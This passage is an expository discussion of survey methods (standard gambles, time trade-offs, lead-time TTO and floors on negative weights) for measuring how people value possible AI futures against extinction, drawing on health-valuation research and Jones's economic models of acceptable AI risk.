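Chaining would let people work with larger numbers. The shorter scale suggested earlier, from the worst future on the list (33333) to the best (11111), is a chained gamble with 33333 in place of extinction. Someone might accept a 10% risk of 33333 to escape future A, and a 50% risk of extinction to escape 33333. Multiplying the two gives 5%, the extinction risk they would accept to escape A.

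The weakness is that every future's result now depends on the same answer about extinction. If the person had said 20% instead of 50%, the acceptable risk for A would fall from 5% to 2%, and the risks for all other futures would fall proportionally. Oliver's finding adds a second problem, because if chained weights come out too high, the survey will understate how much extinction risk people would accept. It would therefore be wise to value a few futures both ways and compare the results.

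### People who refuse any risk

Some respondents will refuse to trade any extinction risk, just as some respondents in Cooper and colleagues' study refused to trade any deaths in the population. Taken literally, refusing even a 1 in a million risk gives every future on the list a weight of practically 1, including the one in which AI disasters kill a tenth of humanity. These respondents may really think that nothing justifies a risk to everyone, but they may also be objecting to the question or find it unrealistic that one option carries no risk.

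An interviewer could address the last possibility by adding a small risk of extinction to both options. Suppose the first option is a 99% chance of future A and a 1% chance of extinction. If the respondent finds this as good as the best future with a 6% risk of extinction, then

$$0.99 \cdot w = 0.94, \qquad w \approx 0.95$$

This is also more realistic, since humanity faces other dangers whatever it does about AI. Someone who still refuses any increase in the risk probably means it. Researchers can then learn more about their views from gambles that don't involve extinction. Cooper and colleagues did much the same when they re-estimated people's utilities without the gambles on death, because the value of life itself was so large that it had obscured the differences between the lives.

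Dropping these people from the sample would make the public look more willing to gamble than it is. It would be better to report how many there are and show the results with and without them.

### A risk to everyone, at unknown odds

Cooper and colleagues' social question is closer to the AI case than a medical gamble is, but the policymaker in it accepts that some share of the population will die, while extinction would kill everyone together. The 3% in their results is therefore not an estimate of the extinction risk people would accept.

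The odds are another difficulty. A surgeon may know from past patients how often an operation kills, but there are no past cases for superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two sets of estimates. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% in answer to a similar question, though its members had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

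A standard gamble can work without the true odds because it measures the risk a person would accept, which is separate from the risk they expect. The two are easy to confuse. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls naming 0.02 as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that might be acceptable in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. He had not given one, although his estimate later turned out to be about 2% as well. If we treat existential catastrophe as extinction, the 0.02 is an indifference point and gives the world without those answers a weight of 0.98.

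To reach a decision, we need to know both the risk a person would accept and the actual risk. A person who gives the present a weight of 0.90 would accept up to a 10% risk of extinction for the best future. If building superintelligence can only lead to extinction or the best future, this person should favour building it if the risk of extinction is 5%, the researchers' median estimate, but oppose it if the risk is 16.2%, their mean estimate. The survey can supply the 10%, but the estimate of the actual risk has to come from somewhere else.

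Respondents may answer using their own estimate of the risk instead of the stated one. Someone who believes superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone may hear "3%" and answer as if the risk were much higher. Interviewers could ask people for their own estimate at the end and check whether those with higher estimates accepted lower risks. If so, some of them may have replaced the stated odds with their own, which would make their weights too high. But people who dislike risk more may also tend to expect more of it, so the check wouldn't settle the matter by itself.

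### What expected utility predicts without asking anyone

Economists have tried to calculate the acceptable risk instead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can adopt an AI that raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but that may kill everyone at the outset. The planner adds up the utility of everyone's future years, with death at 0, and adopts the AI if the risk is below a cut-off $\delta^*$:

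$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}}$$

This is a standard gamble in all but name. If extinction is 0 and successful AI is 1, the fraction is the weight of the world without AI, and the cut-off is one minus that weight. The difference is that Jones gets the utilities from a formula. The utility of a year with consumption $c$ is

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

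where $\gamma$, the risk aversion parameter, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and $\bar{u}$ sets how good it is to be alive at all. (When $\gamma$ is exactly 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction.) Jones chooses $\bar{u}$ so that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000 against $40,000. This rests on a value of around $10 million for a whole life, and US government agencies routinely use values of that size when they set safety policy, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*.

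With $\gamma = 2$ and today's consumption set to 1, the formula becomes $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$. A year is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Jones discounts later years by 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, which makes 2% in total. Over a whole future, the utility per person is then

$$U_{\text{without AI}} = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02 + 0.02} = 325$$

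$$U_{\text{with AI}} = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02 + 0.10} \approx 341.7$$

The world without AI therefore has a weight of $325/341.7 \approx 0.951$, and the cut-off is 4.9%. Jones repeats the calculation for other values of $\gamma$. He also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the death rate as well as raising growth.

| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
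|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At $\gamma = 1.01$, extra consumption keeps much of its value, so the planner would accept a 35% risk of extinction for faster growth. At 2 or 3, the utility that wealth can add has a low upper limit, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives raise the highest acceptable risk much more, because they add whole years of utility.

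That last result matters for the survey because the trial list of AI futures has a line for living standards but none for health or length of life. Respondents with the same values could give very different answers if some assume that the best future includes cures for most diseases and others don't. With $\gamma = 2$, that assumption raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. A real study would have to state how long people live in each future.

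Other models give very different results from Jones's. The most permissive is the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), which counts only the expected years of life of people alive today. If they have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. On a standard gamble scale, this gives the world without superintelligence a weight of $40/1400 \approx 0.03$. The paper's later models add factors such as discounting and the chance to make AI safer by waiting. At the other extreme, the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* may refuse transformative AI altogether if its extinction risk can't be reduced to zero.

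According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones has cautioned that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Researchers could estimate the public's $\gamma$ from the risk that survey respondents accept. If respondents were asked about Jones's two worlds, with growth of 2% and 10%, and typically accepted a risk of about 5%, their answers would fit $\gamma = 2$, while a risk of 35% would fit a value close to 1.

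Respondents' answers might not fit any value of $\gamma$. Jones's planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person's risk of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people think the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the cut-offs. An interviewer could ask the same respondents about both cases and measure how much lower the cut-offs should be.

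## Asking with a time trade-off

A time trade-off replaces the standard gamble's risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years in a described state of health and fewer years in full health, both ending in death. Lang, Attema and Lipman (2023), in *The effect of duration and time preference*, put such choices to 151 adults in the UK by video call, after a practice round about life in a wheelchair.

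*Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013) reviews how researchers search for the indifference point. A common first question is whether the person would rather have ten years in full health or ten years in the health state. Anyone who picks the state has probably misunderstood. The interviewer next offers a choice between ten years in the state and immediate death. People who pick death think the state is worse than dead, and they need a different kind of question. Everyone else chooses between ten years in the state and, say, five years in full health. If they still prefer the state, the interviewer increases the time in full health in steps of a year or six months until the two options seem equally good.

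The sequence of offers can affect the answer. According to the same review, weights are 0.10 to 0.15 higher when interviewers move in small steps than when they alternate between high and low offers, and a higher starting point also raises them.

### Why the weight is x divided by ten

Let $V(t)$ be the value of living $t$ years in full health, and let $w$ be the weight of the state. If the value of a period is its weight multiplied by the value of its length, ten years in the state are worth $w \cdot V(10)$ and $x$ years in full health are worth $V(x)$. At the indifference point these are equal, so

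$$w = \frac{V(x)}{V(10)}$$

If every year counts equally, then $V(t) = t$ and the weight is $x/10$.

The derivation assumes that people multiply the quality of a state by the value of its length, and that a year at the end of the period is worth as much as a year at the beginning. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports that some researchers dispute the first assumption.

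If both assumptions hold, someone who would give up 3 years out of 10 should also give up 6 out of 20 and 12 out of 40. Economists call this constant proportional trade-off. It matters because a health service applies the same weight to a patient who will be ill for two years and to one who will be ill for thirty.

The evidence on whether weights depend on the length of the period is mixed. Lang and colleagues asked the same people about periods of 10 and 20 years and found no systematic difference. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members of the UK public to value mild, moderate and severe hip arthritis, once over ten years and once over roughly the time they expected to live (20 to 50 years). Using both time trade-offs and standard gambles, they found lower weights over the longer period in 11 of 12 comparisons, though only five of the differences were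 statistically significant. In the larger of their two samples, the time trade-off weight for severe arthritis fell from 0.39 to 0.33. Attema and colleagues' review also found that weights tend to fall as the period gets longer, although many studies found no effect or the opposite one.

One reason weights might fall is that a state can become harder to bear the longer it lasts. Lipman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y*, describe people who prefer a severe state to death for a short time but would rather die than live in it for longer. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013), in *Time to tweak the TTO*, found that the length of a state also systematically affected how much each of the EQ-5D's dimensions mattered relative to the others.

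### When later years count for less

Another reason is discounting, which means giving less value to a year the further off it is. Suppose each year is worth about 3% less than the year before. The value of $t$ years is then proportional to $1 - 1.03^{-t}$, and a person who finds 7 years in full health as good as 10 in the state gives the state a weight of

$$w = \frac{1 - 1.03^{-7}}{1 - 1.03^{-10}} \approx \frac{0.187}{0.256} \approx 0.73$$

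The raw weight of 0.70 is too low because this person gives up the last three years, each of which is worth less to them than any of the first seven.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how each respondent values later years. Lipman and colleagues measured this by asking people to choose between two 20-year periods, one with good health followed by chronic back pain and the other with the order reversed. In their worked example, a person finds the two equally good when the change comes after 8 years, so the first 8 years are worth as much to them as the following 12. Two similar questions then split each of these parts into two parts of equal value. When this person says that 6 years in full health are as good as 10 in some state, the correction raises that state's weight from 0.60 to 0.64.

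People answer these questions differently. Among Lang and colleagues' respondents, about 40% valued later years more than earlier ones, 26% valued them less, and the average showed no discounting. The researchers suspect that some people simply liked the story in which health improves. In *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people in the UK the same kind of question and found that most of them discounted the future. Having some respondents first imagine their lives 10 and 20 years ahead in detail made no significant difference. Since the two studies got different results even for the typical person, using one discount rate for everybody looks unsafe.

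Discounting is also only one way extra years can lose value. *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, which reanalyses a survey from Peru, uses a power function, $V(t) = t^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.88$, a trade of 7 years for 10 gives a weight of $0.7^{0.88} \approx 0.73$, the same as with 3% discounting. We cannot tell these two explanations apart from a ten-year question, although they differ greatly over long periods. Under the power function, the person would give up 30% of a period of any length, so constant proportional trade-off holds even though the years do not count equally.

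### People who give up no time

Some respondents will not shorten their lives at all, which gives the state a weight of 1. In Lang and colleagues' ten-year questions, about 14% of the answers people gave for themselves were refusals to give up any time. Attema and colleagues cite an earlier review in which an average of 57% of respondents refused.

The steps are sometimes too large to detect small losses. With six-month steps, the smallest loss a ten-year question can record is 0.05, so someone who would give up only two months looks the same as someone who would give up nothing. Matza and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. In their first sample, 97.5% of people rated mild arthritis above moderate arthritis on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 32.5% gave the two states different weights in the ten-year trade-off. Over the longer period, 54.3% of a smaller group gave them different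 weights.

Other people may refuse to trade because they think life is too valuable, or because they have reasons to stay alive that are unrelated to health, such as their children. Leaving them out would bias the results, as it would in a standard gamble, and Attema and colleagues add that people with less education are more likely to refuse. It seems better to offer smaller steps and then count any remaining refusals as real answers.

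### Trading years of life for money

Researchers have also used the time trade-off outside health. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2018 study that used it to weight levels of life satisfaction. The resulting curve was mildly concave, so a rise from a low level was worth slightly more than an equal rise from a high one.

Attema, Krol and colleagues surveyed 550 Dutch adults for *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* (2017). One question compared ten more years at the respondent's current income with fewer years at the income they said they would need for a comfortable life without worries. Another compared ten years at an income just high enough to make ends meet with fewer years at their current income. The results varied considerably with the procedure, so a single question about income would be a weak basis for a weight.

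The largest study is by Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, who surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents imagined a painless disease that would kill them in $D$ years, which was 4, 10 or 20. A drug would give them $N$ more years, but it would cost so much that they would live in poverty for the rest of their lives. If every year counts equally and a year in poverty has a weight of $w$, taking the drug is better when

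$$w\,(D + N) > D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \frac{D}{D+N}$$

Someone who would take the drug to live 15 years in poverty instead of 10 at their current standard of living therefore gives poverty a weight above 0.67. Each person answered only three such questions, but the researchers varied $D$ and $N$ at random, so they could estimate how the weights were spread across the public. They report $1 - w$, the share of a year's value lost to poverty.

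That share was high, with a mean of 0.71 and a median of 0.95 without discounting. A year in poverty therefore had a weight of 0.29 on average and 0.05 for the median respondent. Discounting at 3% changed these figures little. The median implies that most people in the survey's second wave would refuse the drug even if it extended their lives from 4 years to 44. Decerf and colleagues conclude more cautiously that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one extra year of life.

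Poverty seems unlikely to be nearly as bad as death. In the US, the study's poverty line was $16,800 per person per year, and many people live on less. Nigerians, who had the lowest average income of the seven countries, gave poverty the highest median weight, 0.36. Across the whole sample, richer people were less willing to take the drug. Respondents may have pictured something worse than the poverty line, although showing some of them photographs of a poor household made almost no difference.

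The form of the question may also have contributed. Attema and colleagues' review found that weights are much lower when researchers fix the shorter, better period and vary the longer, worse one, as this survey did. But a differently worded question in the second wave gave a result in the same direction. Asked which life others in their country would choose, 67% of people picked 50 years free from poverty over 75 years in poverty.

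In another version, the drug would halve the respondent's household income, which is close to the worst level of living standards on the trial list of AI futures. If the drug also extended life by half, for example from 20 years to 30, 39% to 78% of people would take it, depending on the country. Those who would take it give life on half their income a weight above 0.67. The match with the AI future is imperfect because most people become poorer in that future, but only one household does in the survey.

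### Choosing between completed lives

People can also trade years for money without a search. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story ran a few paragraphs and covered work, family, friendships and death. The researchers randomly varied the details of 28 basic stories, with death at any age from 60 to 90 and an income up to a third above or below what was normal for the person's job. Because these details varied independently of the rest of the story, a regression can estimate how much income makes up for losing a year of life. The study's registration, *Living Large or Long* (Chandra et al., 2025), lists as one advantage that people do not have to judge very small probabilities.

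After exclusions, the data included 31,272 choices from 3,050 people. People were significantly more likely to choose a story with a longer life, higher income or less hardship at work. But the answers were noisy. People who saw the same pair again about four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time, and two different people agreed on a pair only 61% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's choice did, so a language model might be useful for testing descriptions cheaply before interviews begin.

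The same design could work for AI futures. Each story would describe a life in one of the societies on the list, and the length of that life would vary at random. This design would produce average weights for a large sample, while a time trade-off gives a weight for each person.

### How long humanity lasts

For AI futures, an interviewer has to decide whose years people are trading. One option is humanity's. Respondents would compare 1,000 years of some future with $x$ years of the best future, both followed by extinction. Because both options end in extinction, it sits at zero on the scale, as it should. If every year counts equally, someone who answers 950 gives the future a weight of 0.95, the same as someone who would accept up to a 5% risk of extinction to get the best future instead.

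The trouble is that small amounts of discounting build up over such a long time. Take the person who discounts by 3% a year and trades 7 years for 10, and suppose they give an AI future the same true weight of 0.73. Over 1,000 years, their answer solves

$$1 - 1.03^{-x} = 0.73\,(1 - 1.03^{-1000})$$

which gives about 44 years. Dividing by 1,000 produces a raw weight of 0.04.

| Years in the future being valued | Equally good number of years in the best future | Raw weight |
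|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 0.04 |

The person's opinion of the future is the same in every row. At a 3% discount rate, everything after the first century makes up only about 5% of the total value, so adding more centuries hardly changes the answer. For a 10,000-year future, the answer would still be 44 years, and the raw weight would be 0.004. Someone with the same true weight and the same ten-year answer, but whose values followed the power function, would answer 700 years for a 1,000-year future.

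Researchers can in principle correct an answer for discounting, but for the 1,000-year question the result depends heavily on the discount rate. An answer of 44 years out of 1,000 gives a weight of 0.58 if the respondent discounts at 2%, and 0.82 at 4%. For an answer of 7 years out of 10, the same two rates give 0.72 and 0.74. No survey is likely to measure discount rates precisely enough to correct answers to the 1,000-year question reliably.

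Long periods can also change what people are judging. Ten years in which AI systems make all major decisions might be a bad episode that people can hope to outlive, but a thousand years is a permanent loss of control, and a respondent could reasonably give it a lower weight. The date of extinction matters too, because extinction in 44 years may kill the respondent's children, while extinction in 1,000 years would kill nobody they know. A low answer could therefore come from discounting, a real dislike of permanence or concern for family, and the interviewer would struggle to tell which.

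### Delaying a good future

A second option is to ask how long people would wait for something better. Suppose F, the comfortable future with little work, could start now and last 50 years. The alternative is that the present continues for $d$ years and the best future fills the rest of the 50. If every year counts equally and the present is the zero of the scale, the weight of F is

$$w = 1 - \frac{d}{50}$$

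The person from the earlier sections, who gave F a weight of 0.95 and the present 0.90 with extinction at 0, should be willing to wait 25 years. That makes F worth 0.5 on the scale with the present at 0, the same value we got by converting this person's weights directly.

Fewer people may refuse to answer this version, because nobody has to die in it. It also resembles a real choice. The Americans who told Quinnipiac that they wanted AI companies to slow down were in effect asking for a delay, though the poll did not measure how long a delay they would accept.

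Discounting also distorts the answers here, but in the opposite direction. At a discount rate of 3%, the same person would wait only about 16 or 17 years, because the good years come last, and the raw weight of F would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. Age also affects the answers, since people who do not expect to live another 25 years may see little reason to wait that long.

The larger problem is that the question works only for futures that are better than the present. This person thinks company control of the government is worse than the present, so they would rather wait the full 50 years than have it start now, and there is no indifference point. The same would be true of many futures that people fear. The answers also give no information about extinction, which would have to come from a separate standard gamble.

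### Years of one's own life

The time trade-off works best here when people trade years of their own lives, as in health valuation. An interviewer could describe two countries, one for each future. The respondent chooses between living in the first for 20 years and living in the second, where things are as good as possible, for $x$ years, with death following in both cases. The question uses two countries because respondents might otherwise choose the better society for their children's sake. The instructions should say that the choice affects nobody else.

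Most adults can picture the next 20 years, and discounting has a limited effect on the weights over that time. In the table above, a true weight of 0.73 becomes a raw weight of 0.67, and interviewers could correct most of the difference by asking each respondent whether they would rather have the better society first or last. A period of 40 years would probably help people distinguish futures that differ only slightly, as it did for mild and moderate arthritis, but the weights would need a larger correction.

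Answers to the standard gamble may depend on whether people assume that AI will lengthen their lives. The time trade-off avoids this problem because the interviewer tells people how long they would live in each country.

For the same reason, the question can't measure the survival dimension properly. If respondents know they will live for 20 years, a future in which AI disasters kill one person in ten is bad for them only because other people die. It would be better to keep survival at its best level on every card and measure that dimension with standard gambles.

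The zero of this scale is the respondent's own death, which can't stand in for extinction. But researchers could use the time trade-off only to place futures between the best one, 11111, and the worst one that has no AI disasters, 13333. A standard gamble would then place 13333 between extinction and the best future. Suppose a person's time trades give 0.4 to 13333 and 0.9 to 11311, in which nobody can overrule the AI systems. The second future is then

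$$\frac{0.9 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.83$$

of the way from 13333 to the best future. If the person would accept a 50% risk of extinction to escape 13333, that future has a weight of 0.5 with extinction at 0, and 11311 has a weight of $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.83 \approx 0.92$.

This calculation assumes that people space the futures the same way on a scale of value whether they think about their own lives or everyone's. The UK survey suggests they may not, because its personal and social answers differed on employment and housing. A study should therefore also value a few of the futures with direct gambles on extinction and check whether the weights match.

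## Outcomes judged worse than death or extinction

Some people would rather die at once than live for ten years in extreme pain and unable to wash or dress themselves. The ordinary standard gamble and time trade-off questions cannot measure how bad they think such a state is. In the standard gamble, the interviewer keeps lowering the chance of full health, but these people still choose the gamble at 0%, when it means certain death. In the time trade-off, they prefer even zero years in full health to the state, and as Attema and colleagues point out, the interviewer cannot offer negative years. Both methods stop at a weight of 0, although the true weight is lower.

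Many people judge some health states to be worse than death. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) reanalysed the answers of 983 Dutch people who had each valued ten EQ-5D states, and 601 of them rated at least one state worse than dead.

### Reversing the gamble

The standard gamble can handle such states if death becomes the certain option. The respondent chooses between dying for certain and a gamble with a chance $p$ of full health and a chance $1-p$ of the bad state. At the indifference point, the gamble is worth the same as death, so

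$$0 = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\,w, \qquad w = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who would risk the state only if the chance of full health were at least 50% gives it a weight of −1. If they need a 90% chance, the weight is −9, which puts the state nine times as far below death as full health is above it. At 99% the weight is −99, and the weight has no lower limit.

Near the top of the range, small differences in the answer change the weight a lot. Moving from 98% to 99% takes it from −49 to −99. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data*, a study based on another health questionnaire, avoided the problem by recording $-p$ instead of $-p/(1-p)$. An answer of 90% then counts as −0.9, and no weight can fall below −1.

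### The older time question

The older version of the time trade-off also compares the state with immediate death. The alternative is a life of $T$ years, usually ten, that begins with $T-x$ years in the bad state and ends with $x$ years in full health. The interviewer varies $x$ until the respondent finds this life as good as dying now. If every year counts equally,

$$0 = (T-x)\,w + x, \qquad w = -\frac{x}{T-x}$$

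A person who needs five healthy years to make up for five years in a state gives that state a weight of −1. The lowest possible weight depends on the smallest step the interviewer offers. With quarter-year steps, the most extreme answer is that 9.75 healthy years are needed to make up for three months in the state, which gives $-9.75/0.25 = -39$. With half-year steps, the lowest weight is −19.

Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO*, also object that equal changes in the time spent in the bad state produce unequal changes in the weight. Cutting that time from eight years to seven lowers the weight from −0.25 to −0.43, while cutting it from two years to one lowers it from −4 to −9. Because the length of the bad state varies, respondents are also not valuing the same thing throughout.

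These extreme answers can dominate an average. If nine people give a state 0.5 and one gives it −39, the mean is −3.45. *The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches* (Craig and Busschbach, 2009) reports that the unadjusted means for some states were as low as −9 in the UK's first large EQ-5D survey, held in 1993.

Researchers have usually responded by rescaling the negative answers. Dolan, who produced the UK value set from that survey, divided $x$ by 10 instead of by $10-x$, which is equivalent to recording $-p$ in the gamble. Shaw and colleagues, working on the US value set, divided every negative weight by 39. Both methods keep weights from falling below −1, but they give moderate answers very different weights.

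| Healthy years needed ($x$) | Raw weight | Dolan's rescaling | Shaw's rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

*Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* used Dolan's method for its main results and Shaw's as a check. Craig and Busschbach reject both because no theory of utility implies a limit of −1. Their method divides one sum across all respondents by another instead of averaging each person's ratio. For the ten people above, it gives about 0.50 instead of −3.45, and in the UK data its lowest weight was just above −0.50. But answers that involve less time in the state have less influence on the result, so the people who find a state most unbearable hardly affect it.

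### Healthy years in front

A newer approach gives respondents extra healthy years that they can trade away. In a lead-time TTO, one option is $L$ years in full health followed by $t$ years in the state, and the other is $x$ years in full health. Both end in death. At the indifference point,

$$x = L + t\,w, \qquad w = \frac{x-L}{t}$$

With ten healthy years before five bad ones, an answer of 11 years gives a weight of 0.2 and an answer of 7 years gives −0.6, so the same question can value states better or worse than death. The lowest possible weight is $-L/t$, here −2, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the five bad ones. A lag-time TTO uses the same formula but puts the extra healthy years after the bad state.

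Devlin and colleagues tried three lead times and one lag time on 200 members of the public. Longer lead times let more people express how much they disliked the worst states, but seemed to influence the answers. With a lag time, people gave up less time to avoid severe states. Of those who gave the worst state a negative weight, only 70% said it was worse than dead, so the format may have produced some of the negative weights. Fewer than 5% of respondents had views too extreme for any version to capture, even with follow-up questions.

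The current standard, the composite TTO, begins with the ordinary ten-year question and adds lead time only for respondents who trade away all ten years. Those respondents then compare $x$ years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten in the state. The weight is $(x-10)/10$, so $x = 5$ gives −0.5 and $x = 0$ gives −1. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) explain in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* that earlier tests had used lead or lag time for every state, and many people had rated even mild states as no better than dead.

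Janssen and colleagues gave 121 people in Rotterdam a time trade-off task that puts ten healthy years before the time in poor health. The mean for the worst state in the test, 53555, was −0.104, but the answers clustered at 0 and −1. A value of −1 meant giving up all ten healthy years, and some people who did so would presumably have given up more if they could. The floor of −1 therefore looks like an artefact of the task, since starting with twenty healthy years would have lowered it to −2.

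The formula also assumes that every year counts equally and that the good years do not change how people see the bad ones. If someone discounts later years by 3%, the bad years count for less because they come last, so an answer of 0 really means a weight of −1.34.

### How much negative answers can tell us

The lowest weight in the UK's 1990s value set is −0.594, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), a summary of the new UK study. The lowest weight is −0.285 in the 2018 set for England and −0.567 in the 2026 UK set. Curing someone of the worst state for ten years therefore gains 15.9 QALYs under the 1990s set, 12.9 under the 2018 set and 15.7 under the 2026 set. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that only 5.1% of states in the 2018 set are worse than dead, compared with more than a third in the 1990s set.

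The 1990s figure depends on Dolan's rescaling, so its closeness to the 2026 figure may be partly luck. The two newer studies both used the composite TTO with the same floor of −1, so the difference between their results must come from something else, such as the interviews or the statistical models.

Several researchers have doubted whether negative answers contain much information, because the average of those answers hardly fell as the states got worse. Roudijk and colleagues attribute this to changes in who gives negative answers. Only a few people rate a moderately bad state worse than dead, and they tend to dislike it strongly. As states get worse, more people join them with answers just below zero, which keeps the average steady. When Roudijk and colleagues followed each person separately, weights fell with severity, at least as steeply below zero as above it. So negative answers seem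 to show how bad people think a state is, at least until they reach the floor.

### Surveys on oppression and extinction

Permanent oppression is an obvious candidate for an AI future worse than extinction. The closest entry on the trial list is 13333, in which people are poor and AI systems that nobody can overrule punish disobedience. A future in which AI systems keep huge numbers of people in constant suffering would be worse still, but the list does not include it.

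No published survey appears to ask the public directly how such a future compares with extinction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) came close by asking 396 registered US voters to rate the impact of 18 risks, including extinction and a dystopia in which AI takes over governments and imposes a regime that most people reject. The description of the dystopia mentioned constant surveillance, extreme poverty and bans on religion. But respondents answered on a slider from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so anyone who put extinction at the top could not rate the dystopia as worse.

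Other surveys merge the two outcomes. For example, Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted their question. The word "similarly" treats the outcomes as about equally bad, which a valuation study would need to test. In his *Superintelligence survey* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark asked website visitors which of 12 futures they preferred. The choices included a permanent surveillance state and human extinction, but a question about favourites doesn't show which of two unpopular futures people think is worse.

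The nearest real polls date from the Cold War. During the crisis over Berlin, Gallup asked people in Britain, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time magazine reported that 31% chose communist rule, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. In a 1961 US poll, 82% preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, a web page on the history of civil defence. Nuclear war isn't the same as extinction, though only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving one. The polls suggest that many people would consider some kinds of oppression worse than probable death, and that many would refuse to answer similar questions in a survey on AI.

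Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. On average, their participants thought that it takes more than one happy person to outweigh one unhappy person. Such people could give a negative weight even to a future in which most people are happy, if enough others suffer.

### Asking about futures worse than extinction

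The reversed gamble applies directly to AI futures. An interviewer could say that humanity will certainly die out unless it launches an AI system, which will lead either to the best future or to permanent oppression. The respondent then gives the lowest chance of the best future at which they would launch it. If extinction is weighted 0 and the best future 1, someone who answers 90% gives permanent oppression a weight of −9.

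A lead-time question fits less well. Respondents could compare $x$ years of the best future with 50 years of it followed by 50 years of oppression, with extinction at the end in both cases. But this oppression ends after 50 years, and people may most fear oppression that is permanent. The question also could not produce a value below −1.

A negative weight for the worst future also lowers the weights of futures measured against it. On the shorter scale suggested earlier, a future that scored 0.9 had a full weight of 0.95 when the worst future was worth 0.5. Its weight falls to 0.8 if the worst future is worth −1, and to 0 if the worst is worth −9. A cut-off at −1 would therefore change the weights of quite good futures too.

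### What the floor does to a plan

Suppose a government can choose between two plans. Plan P has a 98% chance of the best future and a 2% chance of permanent oppression. Plan Q has a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction, so it scores 0.90 whatever the weight of oppression. The score of plan P is

$$0.98 + 0.02\,w$$

A respondent who needs a 99% chance of the best future before risking oppression gives oppression a weight of −99. A floor of −1 or −9 would raise that weight to the floor value.

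| Weight used for oppression | Chance of extinction as bad as a 1% chance of oppression | Score of plan P | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (floor at −1) | 2% | 0.96 | P |
| −9 (floor at −9) | 10% | 0.80 | Q |
| −99 (no floor) | 100% | −1.00 | Q |

The ranking changes at a weight of −4. Without a floor, plan P scores below 0, so this person would prefer certain extinction to a 2% chance of oppression. Someone who refuses even a one-in-a-million chance of oppression has a weight of about minus a million or lower, so almost any plan with a realistic chance of it would look worse to them than extinction.

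### Whether to have a floor

The practical reason for a floor is that extreme weights are imprecise and can dominate the mean. If 999 people give a future a weight of 0.5 and one person gives it −1,000,000, the mean is about −1,000, even though that person may only have meant that oppression is terrible.

A floor also limits the extra influence of people with a wide range of weights, but even a floor of −1 doesn't make everyone's influence equal. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* illustrates this with two friends. Rachel thinks the worst state of health is twice as far below full health as death is, and Ross thinks the opposite. Their weights for it are −1 and 0.5. The average is −0.25, which places the state below death, as Rachel does, even though their views mirror each other. Rescaling the weights so that each person's largest possible loss is the same size brings the average to 0. In Polish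 data, the same correction raised the weight of the worst state from −0.41 to −0.25.

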